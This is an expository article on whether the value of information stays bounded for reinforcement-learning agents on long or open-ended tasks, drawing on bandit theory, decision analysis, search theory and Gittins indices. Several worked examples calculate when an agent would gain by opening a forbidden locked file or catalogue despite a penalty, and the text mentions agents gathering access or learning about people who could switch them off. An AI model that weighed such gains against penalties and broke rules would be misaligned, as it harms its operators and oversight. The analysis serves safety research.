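# Does the value of information stay bounded when an AI agent's task is long or open-ended?

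## The proposal, the doubt and three meanings of "bounded"

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The agent usually begins without knowing how the environment responds, so it has to explore, which means taking some actions to gain information rather than immediate reward. Exploration can be risky because the agent may break something, open files it has no permission to read, or gather access and computing power so that it can run more experiments.

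One proposal for making exploring agents safer is to let them seek information only to the extent that it raises the expected return on their task. This task-relative exploration doesn't reward learning for its own sake, so the agent should stop exploring once it understands the task well enough. That is much less clear when the task is long, has no natural end, or is to influence the world.

### Exploring for the task and exploring for its own sake

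The simplest setting for the problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent chooses among several options, called arms, and can learn an arm's average reward only by pulling it. The agent exploits when it pulls the arm that looks best so far, and explores when it pulls another to learn about its reward.

How much an agent should explore depends on how long it has to use what it learns. The agent maximises its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, and its horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count in that sum. Some designers fix the horizon. Others use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor as the agent's chance of surviving each step,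 so an agent with a factor of 1 − 1/T expects to live for about T steps. A factor close to 1 therefore gives the agent a long effective horizon, about 100 steps at 0.99.

The value of information is how much an agent's expected return rises if it can observe something before it chooses. An observation that could not change any of the agent's choices has no value in this sense, however surprising it is.

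Rather than leave exploration to that calculation, many designers add a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for novelty, surprise or learning. The agent then has a reason to explore even where nothing it finds could help with the task. *CDE* (2025), a method for training language models, adds a bonus for responses to which the model itself gave a low probability. It caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward, because an uncapped bonus could dominate training and keep the model exploring without ever settling on good answers. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that some bonuses persist in situations the agent already understands and bias it away from its main task. It proposes a bonus that fades to zero as the agent's understanding grows.

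Novel observations can carry no useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent picks one of two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. Play keeps the display running, with random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows, and reveals nothing about the alarm. A bonus for rarely seen observations favours play: over any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection. Two rewards for surprise lead to the same choice at every discount factor below 1. Other curiosity rewards do better, and Viteri and colleagues prove that some rewards for the total change in the agent's beliefs always favour the more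 informative policy when the number of possible worlds is finite. But even these would reward the agent for finding out about the alarm when the alarm has no bearing on its task. A task-relative agent would inspect only if the answer could change something it does for reward.

The clearest formal version of the task-relative idea is the Bayes-optimal agent. It starts with a probability for each way the environment might be, updates these probabilities as it observes, and takes its own future learning into account when it plans. According to *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019), such an agent reduces its uncertainty only insofar as this helps to maximise expected return within the horizon. In the paper's example, a goal is hidden somewhere in a marked area of a grid. The agent checks the possible cells in a systematic order until it finds the goal, and from then on walks straight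 to it. It has no reason to inspect the remaining cells. The paper adds that exact Bayes-optimal planning is intractable for all but the smallest problems, so any real agent only approximates this behaviour.

The search is expected to stop early because such an agent weighs the possible value of exploring against the rewards it already expects. In *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), this leads the agent to begin exploiting before it is very sure how every part of the environment behaves. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, make the same point by counting bits. Identifying a complex environment completely may take infinitely many bits, and an agent that gathers them indiscriminately may spend its lifetime on irrelevant ones. They recommend instead giving the agent a learning target, a modest amount of knowledge that is enough for acting well.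 They also cite Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, who observed in 1966 that losing one's fortune on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable, even though their worth to the person concerned is very different.

Agents can learn to gather information without a separate reward for it. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on games such as twenty questions, Mastermind and Battleship, and taught them to prefer attempts that succeeded in the fewest turns. Every question uses a turn, so this training discourages unnecessary questions, but the models still became better at seeking information, including in games they had not seen before. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a document-retrieval agent trained only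 on correct answers with a variant that also earned a small bonus for retrieving unusual sets of paragraphs. The agent without the bonus extended its abilities further, but a hardware conflict stopped the other run at the eighth of ten rounds, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### The doubt

The argument for an early stop depends on the task requiring much less than the agent could learn. This is obvious when the task is to find a hidden goal in a small grid, but less obvious when it is to run a laboratory for twenty years or raise a country's rate of economic growth. Almost any fact might help with such a task, and the agent has a long time to use it. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) even explains human curiosity this way, as a search for whatever will improve a person's later responses. If future needs are broad enough, an agent that seeks only useful information could behave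 much like one that seeks information for its own sake. A stronger form of this doubt is the relocation claim, that task-relative exploration moves open-ended information seeking into the goal rather than removing it.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) uses a distinction from psychology between satisfying curiosity about a single question and satiation, the sense of having understood a whole topic. A person's curiosity about a particular question ends as soon as the answer arrives. For example, a mystery reader who learns how the hero escaped does not reread the page, but the same page may raise a new question that keeps them reading. A task-relative agent will drop any question once it has the answer, but that does not show that it will run out of questions worth asking.

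### One pull, worked in full

A small example makes the issue exact. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, analyse a bandit with two arms. The safe arm always pays 0. The other arm has an unknown mean reward $\mu$, which comes from a normal distribution with mean −1, so on average it is the worse choice. The agent lives for $T$ steps, spends the first $n$ of them on the unknown arm, and then stays with whichever arm looks better. Its expected return is

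$$-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat\mu>0)\big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the agent's estimate of $\mu$ after the $n$ trials and $p(\hat\mu>0)$ is the chance that this estimate favours the unknown arm. In their version individual rewards are noisy, and one pull gives only a hint. Take instead the case without noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for $\mu$. A single pull now reveals $\mu$ exactly, so $n = 1$ is enough and the formula becomes

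$$-1 + (T-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)].$$

The −1 is the average reward from the pull. The expectation is the average gain for each remaining step. The unknown arm is better than the safe one with probability of about 0.159, and in those cases its mean is about 0.525 on average. Otherwise the agent returns to the safe arm and earns 0. The average gain is therefore 0.159 × 0.525, or about 0.083 per step.

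An agent that never tries the unknown arm earns 0, so the pull is worthwhile only if the later gains add up to more than 1. With a lifetime of 13 steps, 12 remain after the pull, and 12 × 0.0833 is just under 1. With 14 steps, the pull is worthwhile. If the agent has a discount factor instead of a fixed lifetime, the pull becomes worthwhile at a factor of about 0.923, which corresponds to about 13 steps by Murphy's rule.

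Beyond that point, the net value of the pull keeps rising with the agent's lifetime. It is about 7 for a lifetime of 100 steps, 82 for 1,000 steps and more than 83,000 for a million, and no finite number bounds it for all lifetimes. Yet an agent with a million steps makes only one exploratory pull, the same as an agent with 14, because that pull reveals everything about the arm. If the agent keeps pulling the arm after that, it is exploiting the arm's high reward rather than exploring.

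This result depends a good deal on the absence of noise, since with noisy rewards a longer life can justify more pulls. But the threshold remains when noise is added. The neural networks that Lange and Sprekeler trained on the noisy version also explored or didn't explore much as the theory predicts.

### Ceiling, satiation and restraint

"The value of information is bounded" can mean at least three things, and the example keeps them apart.

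There is a *ceiling* if the total value of all information has a finite upper limit. In the example, complete knowledge of the arm, given to the agent before its first step, would be worth 0.083 × T, so the limit is finite for any one lifetime but grows in proportion to it. A designer can stop this growth with a discount factor. At a factor of 0.99, the same knowledge is worth at most about 8.3 however long the agent runs, though this ceiling rises without limit as the factor approaches 1.

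*Satiation* means that after a finite amount of learning, no further information adds more to the agent's return than acquiring it takes away. The example has satiation for every lifetime, even though the ceiling grows without limit as the lifetime gets longer. The value of information can also be bounded without satiation. For example, an endless series of lessons might add 1/2 to the agent's return, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, with half of each gain lost to acquiring the lesson. Together the lessons are worth no more than 1, but there is always another worth taking.

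*Restraint* means that the value of information stays below the penalty for getting it in harmful or unauthorised ways. Neither a ceiling nor satiation guarantees this, because a single break-in may give the agent all the information it needs. Suppose the casino keeps the arm's true mean in a locked file. An agent that lives for at least 14 steps can learn the mean honestly with one pull, so opening the file saves it only the cost of that pull and the step it takes, about 1.08 in all. This saving does not grow with the agent's lifetime, and a penalty of 2 for opening the file would deter the agent however long it lives.

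Suppose instead that the agent must commit to a single arm for its whole life before the first pull. It then has no honest way to learn, and the file is worth 0.083 × T. A penalty of 10 deters an agent that lives for 120 steps but not one that lives for 121. Restraint in a long task therefore depends heavily on whether the agent has a harmless way to learn the same thing, and on how much reward the agent gives up by using it. It also depends on the penalty being part of the return that the agent maximises. If only the task's reward counts, a break-in lowers the agent's return only by the amount it lowers that reward, which may be zero.

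Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. A ceiling can mostly be studied mathematically, by calculating how much better a fully informed agent would do for a given reward size and horizon, and whether that advantage levels off as the stakes grow. Testing for satiation requires counting exploratory actions, either in proofs about optimal learners or in experiments that lengthen an agent's life and record when it stops exploring. Neither kind of result settles the question of restraint. The most direct evidence on restraint comes from agents that have a forbidden source of information within reach, preferably in experiments that vary across trials how much the agent must give up to use the permitted alternative.

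### Three ways for a task to be large

Talk of "long or open-ended" tasks runs together several features that affect the value of information differently.

The simplest is duration. Murphy distinguishes tasks with a fixed and known number of steps from continual tasks, in which the agent may interact with its environment forever. For continual tasks, designers commonly use the average reward instead of the sum. An agent that runs longer can use each fact more often, so each fact is worth more. But a longer run does not by itself create more facts to learn, so the million-step agent in the example still needs only one pull.

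A task can also be large because it covers many possible goals. In what Murphy calls a goal-conditioned problem, the agent receives a goal along with its observations and is rewarded for reaching it. Each attempt may be short, but the amount of useful knowledge grows with the number of goals. If an agent must be ready for any of a hundred goals, each with its own unknown arm, it may have to make a hundred pulls instead of the one in the example.

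Finally, the task may reach into the wider world. In a bandit problem, as Murphy notes, the agent's actions bring it rewards and change its beliefs but have no effect on the world outside. An agent that has to raise a company's sales or slow the spread of a disease acts on a world that responds. What it learned last year may no longer hold, partly because of what it has done since. Facts about other people also matter to it, including people who could help it, compete with it or switch it off, and some ways of finding out about them are themselves harmful.

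## What decision theory says about the worth of information as the stakes grow

Decision theorists can put a price on the answer to a question before anyone knows the answer. The method comes from the 1966 article in which Howard made his remark about whale steak, and which appears again in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain fact for a fee, and he worked out the highest fee worth paying. Write $a$ for an action, $s$ for the unknown state of the world and $u(a,s)$ for the payoff. The expected value of perfect information is then

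$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a u(a,s)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big].$$

In the first term, the agent learns the state before it picks an action, and the expectation averages over every state it might learn. In the second, it must pick one action without knowing the state. Definitions differ slightly. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer measured the gain in money in 1959, Raiffa and Schlaifer measured it in expected utility in 1961, and Howard used the most that the decision maker should pay for the information. For an agent that maximises expected return, the three definitions give the same value.

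Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would raise this to 28/96, and knowing the rival bid would raise it to 54/96. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then choose whether to win, since it can bid just below the rival.

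Knowing both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, because a company that knows both never takes a contract at a loss. Valuing facts one at a time can therefore understate their combined value.

The value of information also rises with the size of the contract. If one unit is a million dollars, exact knowledge of the company's own cost is worth about $10,400, so a $20,000 study to obtain it would be a waste. If the contract is twice as large, the same knowledge is worth about $20,800, slightly more than the study would cost.

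### A ceiling on all information together

Howard pointed out that no experiment on an uncertain quantity can be worth more than learning the quantity exactly. The value of learning everything that bears on the payoff is therefore an upper limit on the value of all information together. If every possible payoff lies between $m$ and $M$, this limit is at most $M-m$, because a fully informed agent gets at most $M$ and an uninformed one gets at least $m$. The lecture slides *The value of information* offer another way to see this. Perfect information is worth exactly what the agent expects to lose by acting without it, and no single loss can exceed the range of payoffs.

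The value of information can come close to that limit. If a prize worth 1 lies behind one of $N$ doors and the agent may open only one, a guess wins $1/N$ on average, so knowing the right door is worth $1-1/N$. This is 0.5 with two doors and 0.99 with a hundred.

If an agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and has discount factor $\gamma$, its return is at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This ceiling is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 when $\gamma = 0.999$. Without discounting, it equals the number of steps. The value of everything the agent could learn cannot exceed this ceiling, however broad the task is. An agent that runs a country's economy has far more to learn than one that sorts parcels, but the ceiling is the same for both if they have the same reward scale and discount factor.

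A designer could in principle use this ceiling to deter an agent from breaking into systems for information. If a break-in brings a certain and immediate penalty larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$, no information the agent obtains can make up for it. But at a discount factor of 0.999, the penalty has to exceed 1,000, the most reward the agent could collect in its lifetime. If the agent expects to be caught only one time in ten, the penalty must be ten times larger. An agent that cannot tell which acts are penalized also has a strong reason to find out.

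### Free information and the choices it can change

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility, so its worth has a floor of zero as well as a ceiling. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer: why should someone betting on a horse prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct for the evidence they use? Good answered that the better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well. Ramsey had already proved a version of this in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note he wrote in the 1920s and never published, and Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

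The proof compares two ways of choosing. Suppose an observation has possible results $e_1, e_2, \dots$, and let $U(a\mid e_k)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ given result $e_k$. Then

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\max_a U(a\mid e_k)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k P(e_k)\,U(a\mid e_k).$$

An agent that makes an observation before acting can choose the best action for each possible result, instead of one action for all of them. It can also ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, so observing cannot leave it worse off in expectation. Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero when the same action is best after every possible result, or when the agent is already certain what the result will be.

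Knowing a fact has positive value only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. Good's theorem alone therefore does not show that almost any knowledge has positive value. Which facts could change the agent's actions depends on how the causes in its environment connect to its choices and rewards.

Ramsey's version comes closer to the stronger conclusion because it assumes more about the choice. In Skyrms's account, the agent adjusts continuous controls, and the best setting changes with the probability of some proposition. Any evidence that shifts the probability also shifts the best setting, so it has positive value. The case for the value of "almost any knowledge" is therefore much stronger for an agent with many finely adjustable controls than for one with only a few possible actions.

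Good's theorem also gives an agent no reason to stop observing. If observations use no resources, the agent loses nothing by making them forever, even when they have no value. A reason to stop has to come from the resources that observing uses, even if the only one is time.

### What counts as free

The theorem's conditions are easy to violate when an agent learns by acting. Pruss (2026) extends the theorem from observations to experiments, and his argument requires that running an experiment without reading the result leaves the agent exactly as well off as not running it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up beforehand by lighting it to check that it is dry.

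Skyrms makes two further assumptions explicit. The agent must be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly after the observation, and that it will then take the action that looks best. An agent that expects to misread the evidence may be right to refuse it.

The theorem also depends on which decision theory the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms supposes that the agent may first look inside. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and this is evidence that the opaque box is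 empty, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory turns down the free look.

Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, has its own exceptions. In a case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she expected it not to. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, looking convinces it that the predictor foresaw this, so it takes the black box, which, before looking, it values at only 50 cents.

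Wheeler describes a common reply, that all such cases involve a hidden cost of learning. This fits another example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, in which a reader spoils a crime novel by finding out who did it. It fits the boxes less well, because looking out of the window removes no money from either box. Either way, these exceptions give an agent reasons to turn information down, so they don't support the worry about endless searching.

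### When a hint is worth nothing at any stake

Doubling every payoff doubles the value of any given piece of information. But information worth zero stays at zero, and even information relevant to the task can be worth zero. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value.

An example with only two actions shows why. Suppose an agent can decline a gamble and get 0, or accept it and win 1 if a machine works and lose 1 if it doesn't. The agent thinks the machine has a 30% chance of working, so it declines. Now suppose it can first buy a test that is correct with probability $q$, whether or not the machine works. A favourable result makes the gamble worth taking only if $0.3q > 0.7(1-q)$, or $q > 0.7$. Up to that point, the test cannot change the decision and is worth nothing. Above it, the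 test is worth $q-0.7$, which reaches 0.3 for a perfect test.

Multiplying the stakes by $H$ makes a test with accuracy $q$ above the 0.7 threshold worth $H(q-0.7)$. The threshold doesn't change, so a test that is right 65% of the time is worthless to this agent even with a million at stake.

Weak tests can be valuable in combination. Suppose each test is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. One or two favourable results don't justify the gamble, but three do. The three tests together are worth 0.02 per unit of stake, even though one or two would be worth nothing. An agent that considered only the next test would never start, while one that planned ahead would buy all three if they were cheap enough. So an agent hasn't necessarily reached satiation when the next observation is worth nothing by itself.

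*Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* concludes that if the first bit of information has no marginal value but all of it together has some, returns must increase somewhere in between. Papers disagree about how often this happens. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* notes that the original proof assumes finitely many states and signals, which excludes most economic models of information gathering, and gives conditions for a more general setting. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on the source of information, not on the agent's preferences. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the answer depends largely on how one measures the amount of information. On one natural measure, returns never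 increase. In the machine example, a ticket with a 1% chance of revealing the exact answer is already worth 0.003, while a slightly accurate test is worth nothing.

A finely adjustable choice behaves differently. Suppose the agent sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, the right setting is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent loses $H$ times the square of its error. With no information the best setting is 0.5 and the expected loss is $H/4$. After a test that is right with probability $q$, the expected loss falls to $Hq(1-q)$, so the test is worth

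$$H\left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The marginal value of a very weak test is still zero, because doubling its small advantage over a coin toss quadruples its worth. But any advantage gives the test some worth, so large enough stakes will always justify its cost. A test that is right 51% of the time is worth $H/10{,}000$. If it costs 0.01, it is worth running once $H$ exceeds 100. With a dial, then, raising the stakes makes ever weaker tests worth running, which does not happen with the menu of two actions.

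### How long a search lasts

In many tasks the agent is looking for a better option, such as a cheaper supplier or a more effective drug. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. The agent faces a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. It can stop at any time and keep the best prize it has found. Weitzman gave each box a reservation price $z$, the certain prize that would make the agent indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. If opening a box takes no time, $z$ solves

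$$c=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x-z,0)\big],$$

where $c$ is the fee and $x$ the unknown prize. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box improves on $z$. The best policy is to open boxes in order of their reservation prices and stop as soon as the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

This rule favours long shots. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop one process that saves 100 or 55 with equal probability, or another that saves 240 with 20% probability and nothing otherwise. The first is cheaper and quicker to develop and saves more on average. But with Weitzman's development costs and interest rate, the reservation price is about 58 for the second process and 56 for the first, so the department should try the second first. Success would end the search, and after a failure the department could still develop the first. An agent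 that places no value on novelty may therefore start with the option that has the lowest average payoff, which could look like curiosity to an observer.

To see what the stakes do, suppose that all the boxes are alike and the supply is unlimited. Each draw costs $c$ and reveals a quality that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. When the agent stops, it receives the best quality it has found multiplied by a stake $H$, which might be the number of times it will use the option. Searching takes no time away from $H$. If the best quality so far is $z$, another draw beats it with probability $1-z$, and by $(1-z)/2$ on average. The draw is therefore worth $H(1-z)^2/2$, and the agent should stop when this falls to $c$, which happens at

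$$z=1-\sqrt{2c/H}.$$

Each draw clears this threshold with probability $1-z$, so the expected number of draws is $\sqrt{H/2c}$. With $c=0.01$, the agent makes on average about 7 draws at a stake of 1, 71 at a stake of 100, and 707 at a stake of 10,000. The search always ends, but no fixed number of draws is enough for every stake. A hundredfold increase in the stake makes the search ten times longer, even though there is less and less room for improvement.

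The expected number of draws depends heavily on how quality is distributed. If quality has no upper limit and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the expected number is $H/c$, so the search grows in proportion to the stake. If exceptional finds are more common, so that the chance of exceeding any quality $x$ above 1 is $1/x^2$, the expected number is $(H/c)^2$. A limited supply of $N$ options caps the search at $N$ draws, however large the stake. The table gives the expected number of draws when each draw costs 0.01.

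| Stake | 100 options, quality 0 to 1 | Unlimited options, quality 0 to 1 | Exponential qualities | Chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 54 | 71 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 93 | 707 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

In the last two columns, perfect information has no finite worth, but the agent still stops searching. The supply is unlimited and quality has no maximum, so a clairvoyant could always point to a better option than any the agent can name. The agent stops because the average improvement from another draw eventually falls below the fee.

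The example also shows how higher stakes increase an agent's incentive to break a rule. Suppose a forbidden catalogue lists the quality of every option. With unlimited options between 0 and 1, an honest searcher ends up $\sqrt{2cH}$ short of a perfect option, counting both the fees it paid and the shortfall in its final choice. The catalogue is worth exactly this difference, which is 0.14 at a stake of 1, 1.4 at 100 and 14 at 10,000. A penalty of 10 therefore stops deterring the agent once the stake passes 5,000. In the casino example, the temptation to open the locked file stayed the same however long the agent lived, because one honest pull revealed everything in it. Here the temptation grows with the stake, even though the agent can always search honestly.

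A more patient agent searches longer, much as an agent with a larger stake does. Suppose draws have no fee, but each takes one step in which the agent earns nothing, and after stopping it earns its chosen quality at every step forever. Weitzman's formula with discounting then gives about 7.6 draws at a discount factor of 0.99, 71 at 0.9999 and 708 at 0.999999. Here too, making the effective horizon a hundred times longer means roughly ten times as much searching.

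These figures assume that the agent knows how qualities are distributed and that one draw reveals an option's quality exactly. An agent that must learn the distribution might take an excellent find as a sign that still better ones exist. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that simple reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. When each trial gives only a noisy estimate of quality, the agent may have to try the same option many times, which Weitzman's model does not cover.

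In the exponential case, unbounded utility removes the ceiling on the value of information, but the search still ends because the average quality is finite. If the average is infinite, the stopping rule fails. Suppose the chance of exceeding any quality $x$ above 1 is $1/x$. The expected gain from another draw is then infinite whatever the agent already has, so no reservation price solves Weitzman's equation, and no finite cost per draw makes stopping the better choice. Good's comparison also fails, since both sides can be infinite. A designer can restore the stopping point by capping the quality that counts toward utility. With a cap of one million, a stake of 1 and a cost of 0.01 per draw, the agent stops after about 990,000 draws on average.

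## Theorems on how long an optimal learner keeps exploring

In Weitzman's model a single draw reveals how good an option is, but in most tasks an agent has to use an option many times to find out, so it keeps learning as it collects rewards. Bandit theory has exact results on how long this learning continues, at least when the environment doesn't change and is limited in size.

### Why an optimal agent settles down

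Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, illustrate the basic argument with a student and a geometry teacher. Each day the student recites as many digits of π as he likes. The teacher pays him if every digit is right and charges him if any digit is wrong, and both amounts rise with the length of the sequence. Suppose that the payments have an upper limit and the student maximises his discounted return. If on some day his best choice is to recite only the digits he already knows, he learns nothing, so the same recital is his best choice on every later day.

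The argument assumes bounded rewards and a constant discount factor. Some optimal policy then assigns one action to each state of knowledge, regardless of the date. An agent following this policy cannot switch from exploiting back to exploring unless it observes something that changes its beliefs.

The best choice for an agent with a fixed lifetime does depend on the date, but the time it has left can only shrink, and the value of anything it might learn shrinks too. In the earlier example of the unknown arm, an agent that lives for 14 steps should pull the arm at once. If it spends the first step on something else, it has 13 left and the pull is no longer worthwhile. Only outside events, such as a longer lifetime or a change in the arms, could make exploring worthwhile again.

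With noisy rewards the argument doesn't apply directly, because the agent learns a little each time it repeats a choice, and a long run of bad results from its favourite arm could lead it to try the others again. But Arumugam and colleagues note that when rewards are bounded, there is an optimal policy that eventually exploits with probability 1, even with infinitely many actions. Their paper studies an environment with unbounded rewards, where there is always more useful information to gain and this guarantee fails.

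### Stopping on the wrong arm

An optimal agent may settle on the wrong choice, as Michael Rothschild proved in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). In his model, a shop can charge one of two prices. It doesn't know what fraction of customers will buy at each price, and can learn this only by charging that price and counting sales. Even if the shop chooses prices optimally to maximise its discounted profit, there is a positive probability that it will try the better price only finitely many times and then charge the worse one forever.

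This happens because a test costs the shop something today, while the chance that one more test will change its mind keeps falling. The shop could rule out a permanent mistake only by testing both prices forever, and the discounted gain from doing so is smaller than the cost. Two shops that start with the same beliefs and face the same kind of customers can therefore settle on different prices if their first few customers happen to behave differently. Rothschild offered this as one reason prices for the same good differ between shops.

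Satiation is therefore weak evidence that the agent has understood its task. An agent can stop exploring while it is wrong about which action is best, and it may then collect no evidence that could correct the mistake.

### What an untried arm is worth

John Gittins found a way to measure how much a patient agent should favour an arm it knows little about. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, calculates this measure by letting the agent choose at every step between the uncertain arm and a safe arm that always pays $\lambda$. The Gittins index is the value of $\lambda$ at which the agent is indifferent between the two at the start. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes it as the highest price still worth paying for the chance to keep playing.

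Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, give the general formula. If $x$ is what the agent currently knows about the arm, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the index is

$$\nu(x)=\max_{\tau>0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t \mid x\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t \mid x\right]}.$$

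Here $\tau$ is a rule for when to give up on the arm, which may depend on the results so far. The numerator is the expected discounted reward before quitting, and the denominator is the expected discounted time. The index is the best average reward the agent can get from the arm if it is free to quit. Being able to quit makes uncertainty attractive, since the agent can keep the arm if it turns out to be good and drop it if not.

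Gittins proved that an agent with a constant discount factor and no final step maximises its return by always playing the arm with the highest index. Each arm's index depends only on that arm, so a problem with a hundred arms splits into a hundred single-arm problems.

The simplest arms give a reward of 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail, like coins with unknown biases. The state of such an arm is the agent's current beliefs about its success rate, as *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains. Suppose the agent initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) calculates the indices for discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with medical treatments as the arms. It lists total discounted rewards, so the table below multiplies its values by $1-\gamma$ to give rewards per step. The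 figures for 0.99 come from Gittins's own published tables.

| Discount factor | Untried arm | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.376 | 0.280 |
| 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.426 | 0.318 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
| 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.701 | 0.567 |
| Expected success rate | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would pass up a guaranteed reward of 0.86 per step to try an arm that it expects to yield 0.5.

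If the agent also has a safe arm that yields 0.6, then at a discount factor of 0.5 it never tries the unknown arm, because 0.559 is less than 0.6. At 0.75 and 0.9, it tries the unknown arm but abandons it for good if the first pull fails. At 0.99, it pulls the arm again after a first failure and abandons it only if the second pull fails too.

These figures quantify Rothschild's result. The unknown arm has a 40% chance of being better than the safe one. When it is better, the agent with a factor of 0.5 always misses out on it, and the agent with a factor of 0.9 abandons it 20% of the time, because the first pull fails. The agent with a factor of 0.99 abandons it after two failures at the start in only about 5% of these cases, though it may abandon it later after mixed results.

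An agent that has stopped exploring may still gain from information that it can get by sacrificing less reward. Suppose a locked file contains the unknown arm's true success rate, as in the casino example. After one failure, the agent with a factor of 0.9 has given up on the arm, but reading the file would still be worth 0.21 to it in total. After two failures, the agent with a factor of 0.99 has also given up, and the file is worth 0.64 to it. Each agent would read the file if doing so reduced its total reward by less than these amounts.

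### Why the attraction of uncertainty fades

If an arm's expected success rate stays the same, its index falls as the agent learns more about it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the index in Katehakis and Derman's tables is 0.703 for an untried arm, 0.537 after 9 successes and 9 failures, and 0.504 after 99 of each. The expected success rate is 0.5 in all three cases, so the value of the chance to learn falls from 0.203 to 0.004 per step.

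*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) extends this pattern from yes-or-no rewards to a broad family of reward distributions. It also proves that, if an arm's expected reward is held fixed, an optimal agent expects a higher total payoff the less it knows about that arm. This is again because the agent can drop the arm if it turns out to be bad.

Noise lowers the indices because it slows learning. If one pull revealed an untried arm's true success rate, its index would be 0.760 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.909 at 0.99. Edwards uses this assumption to get an upper bound on the true index before calculating it.

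As the discount factor approaches 1, the agent spends a growing share of its life exploring. Frank Kelly showed in 1981 that in this limit, under a technical condition on the agent's initial beliefs, the optimal rule for arms that either succeed or fail is to play the arm with the fewest failures so far. An agent following this rule can switch from an arm with 90 successes and 10 failures to one with 1 success and 9 failures. For discount factors below 1, Kelly described an agent that starts close to this rule, gradually departs from it, and finally plays the same arm forever.

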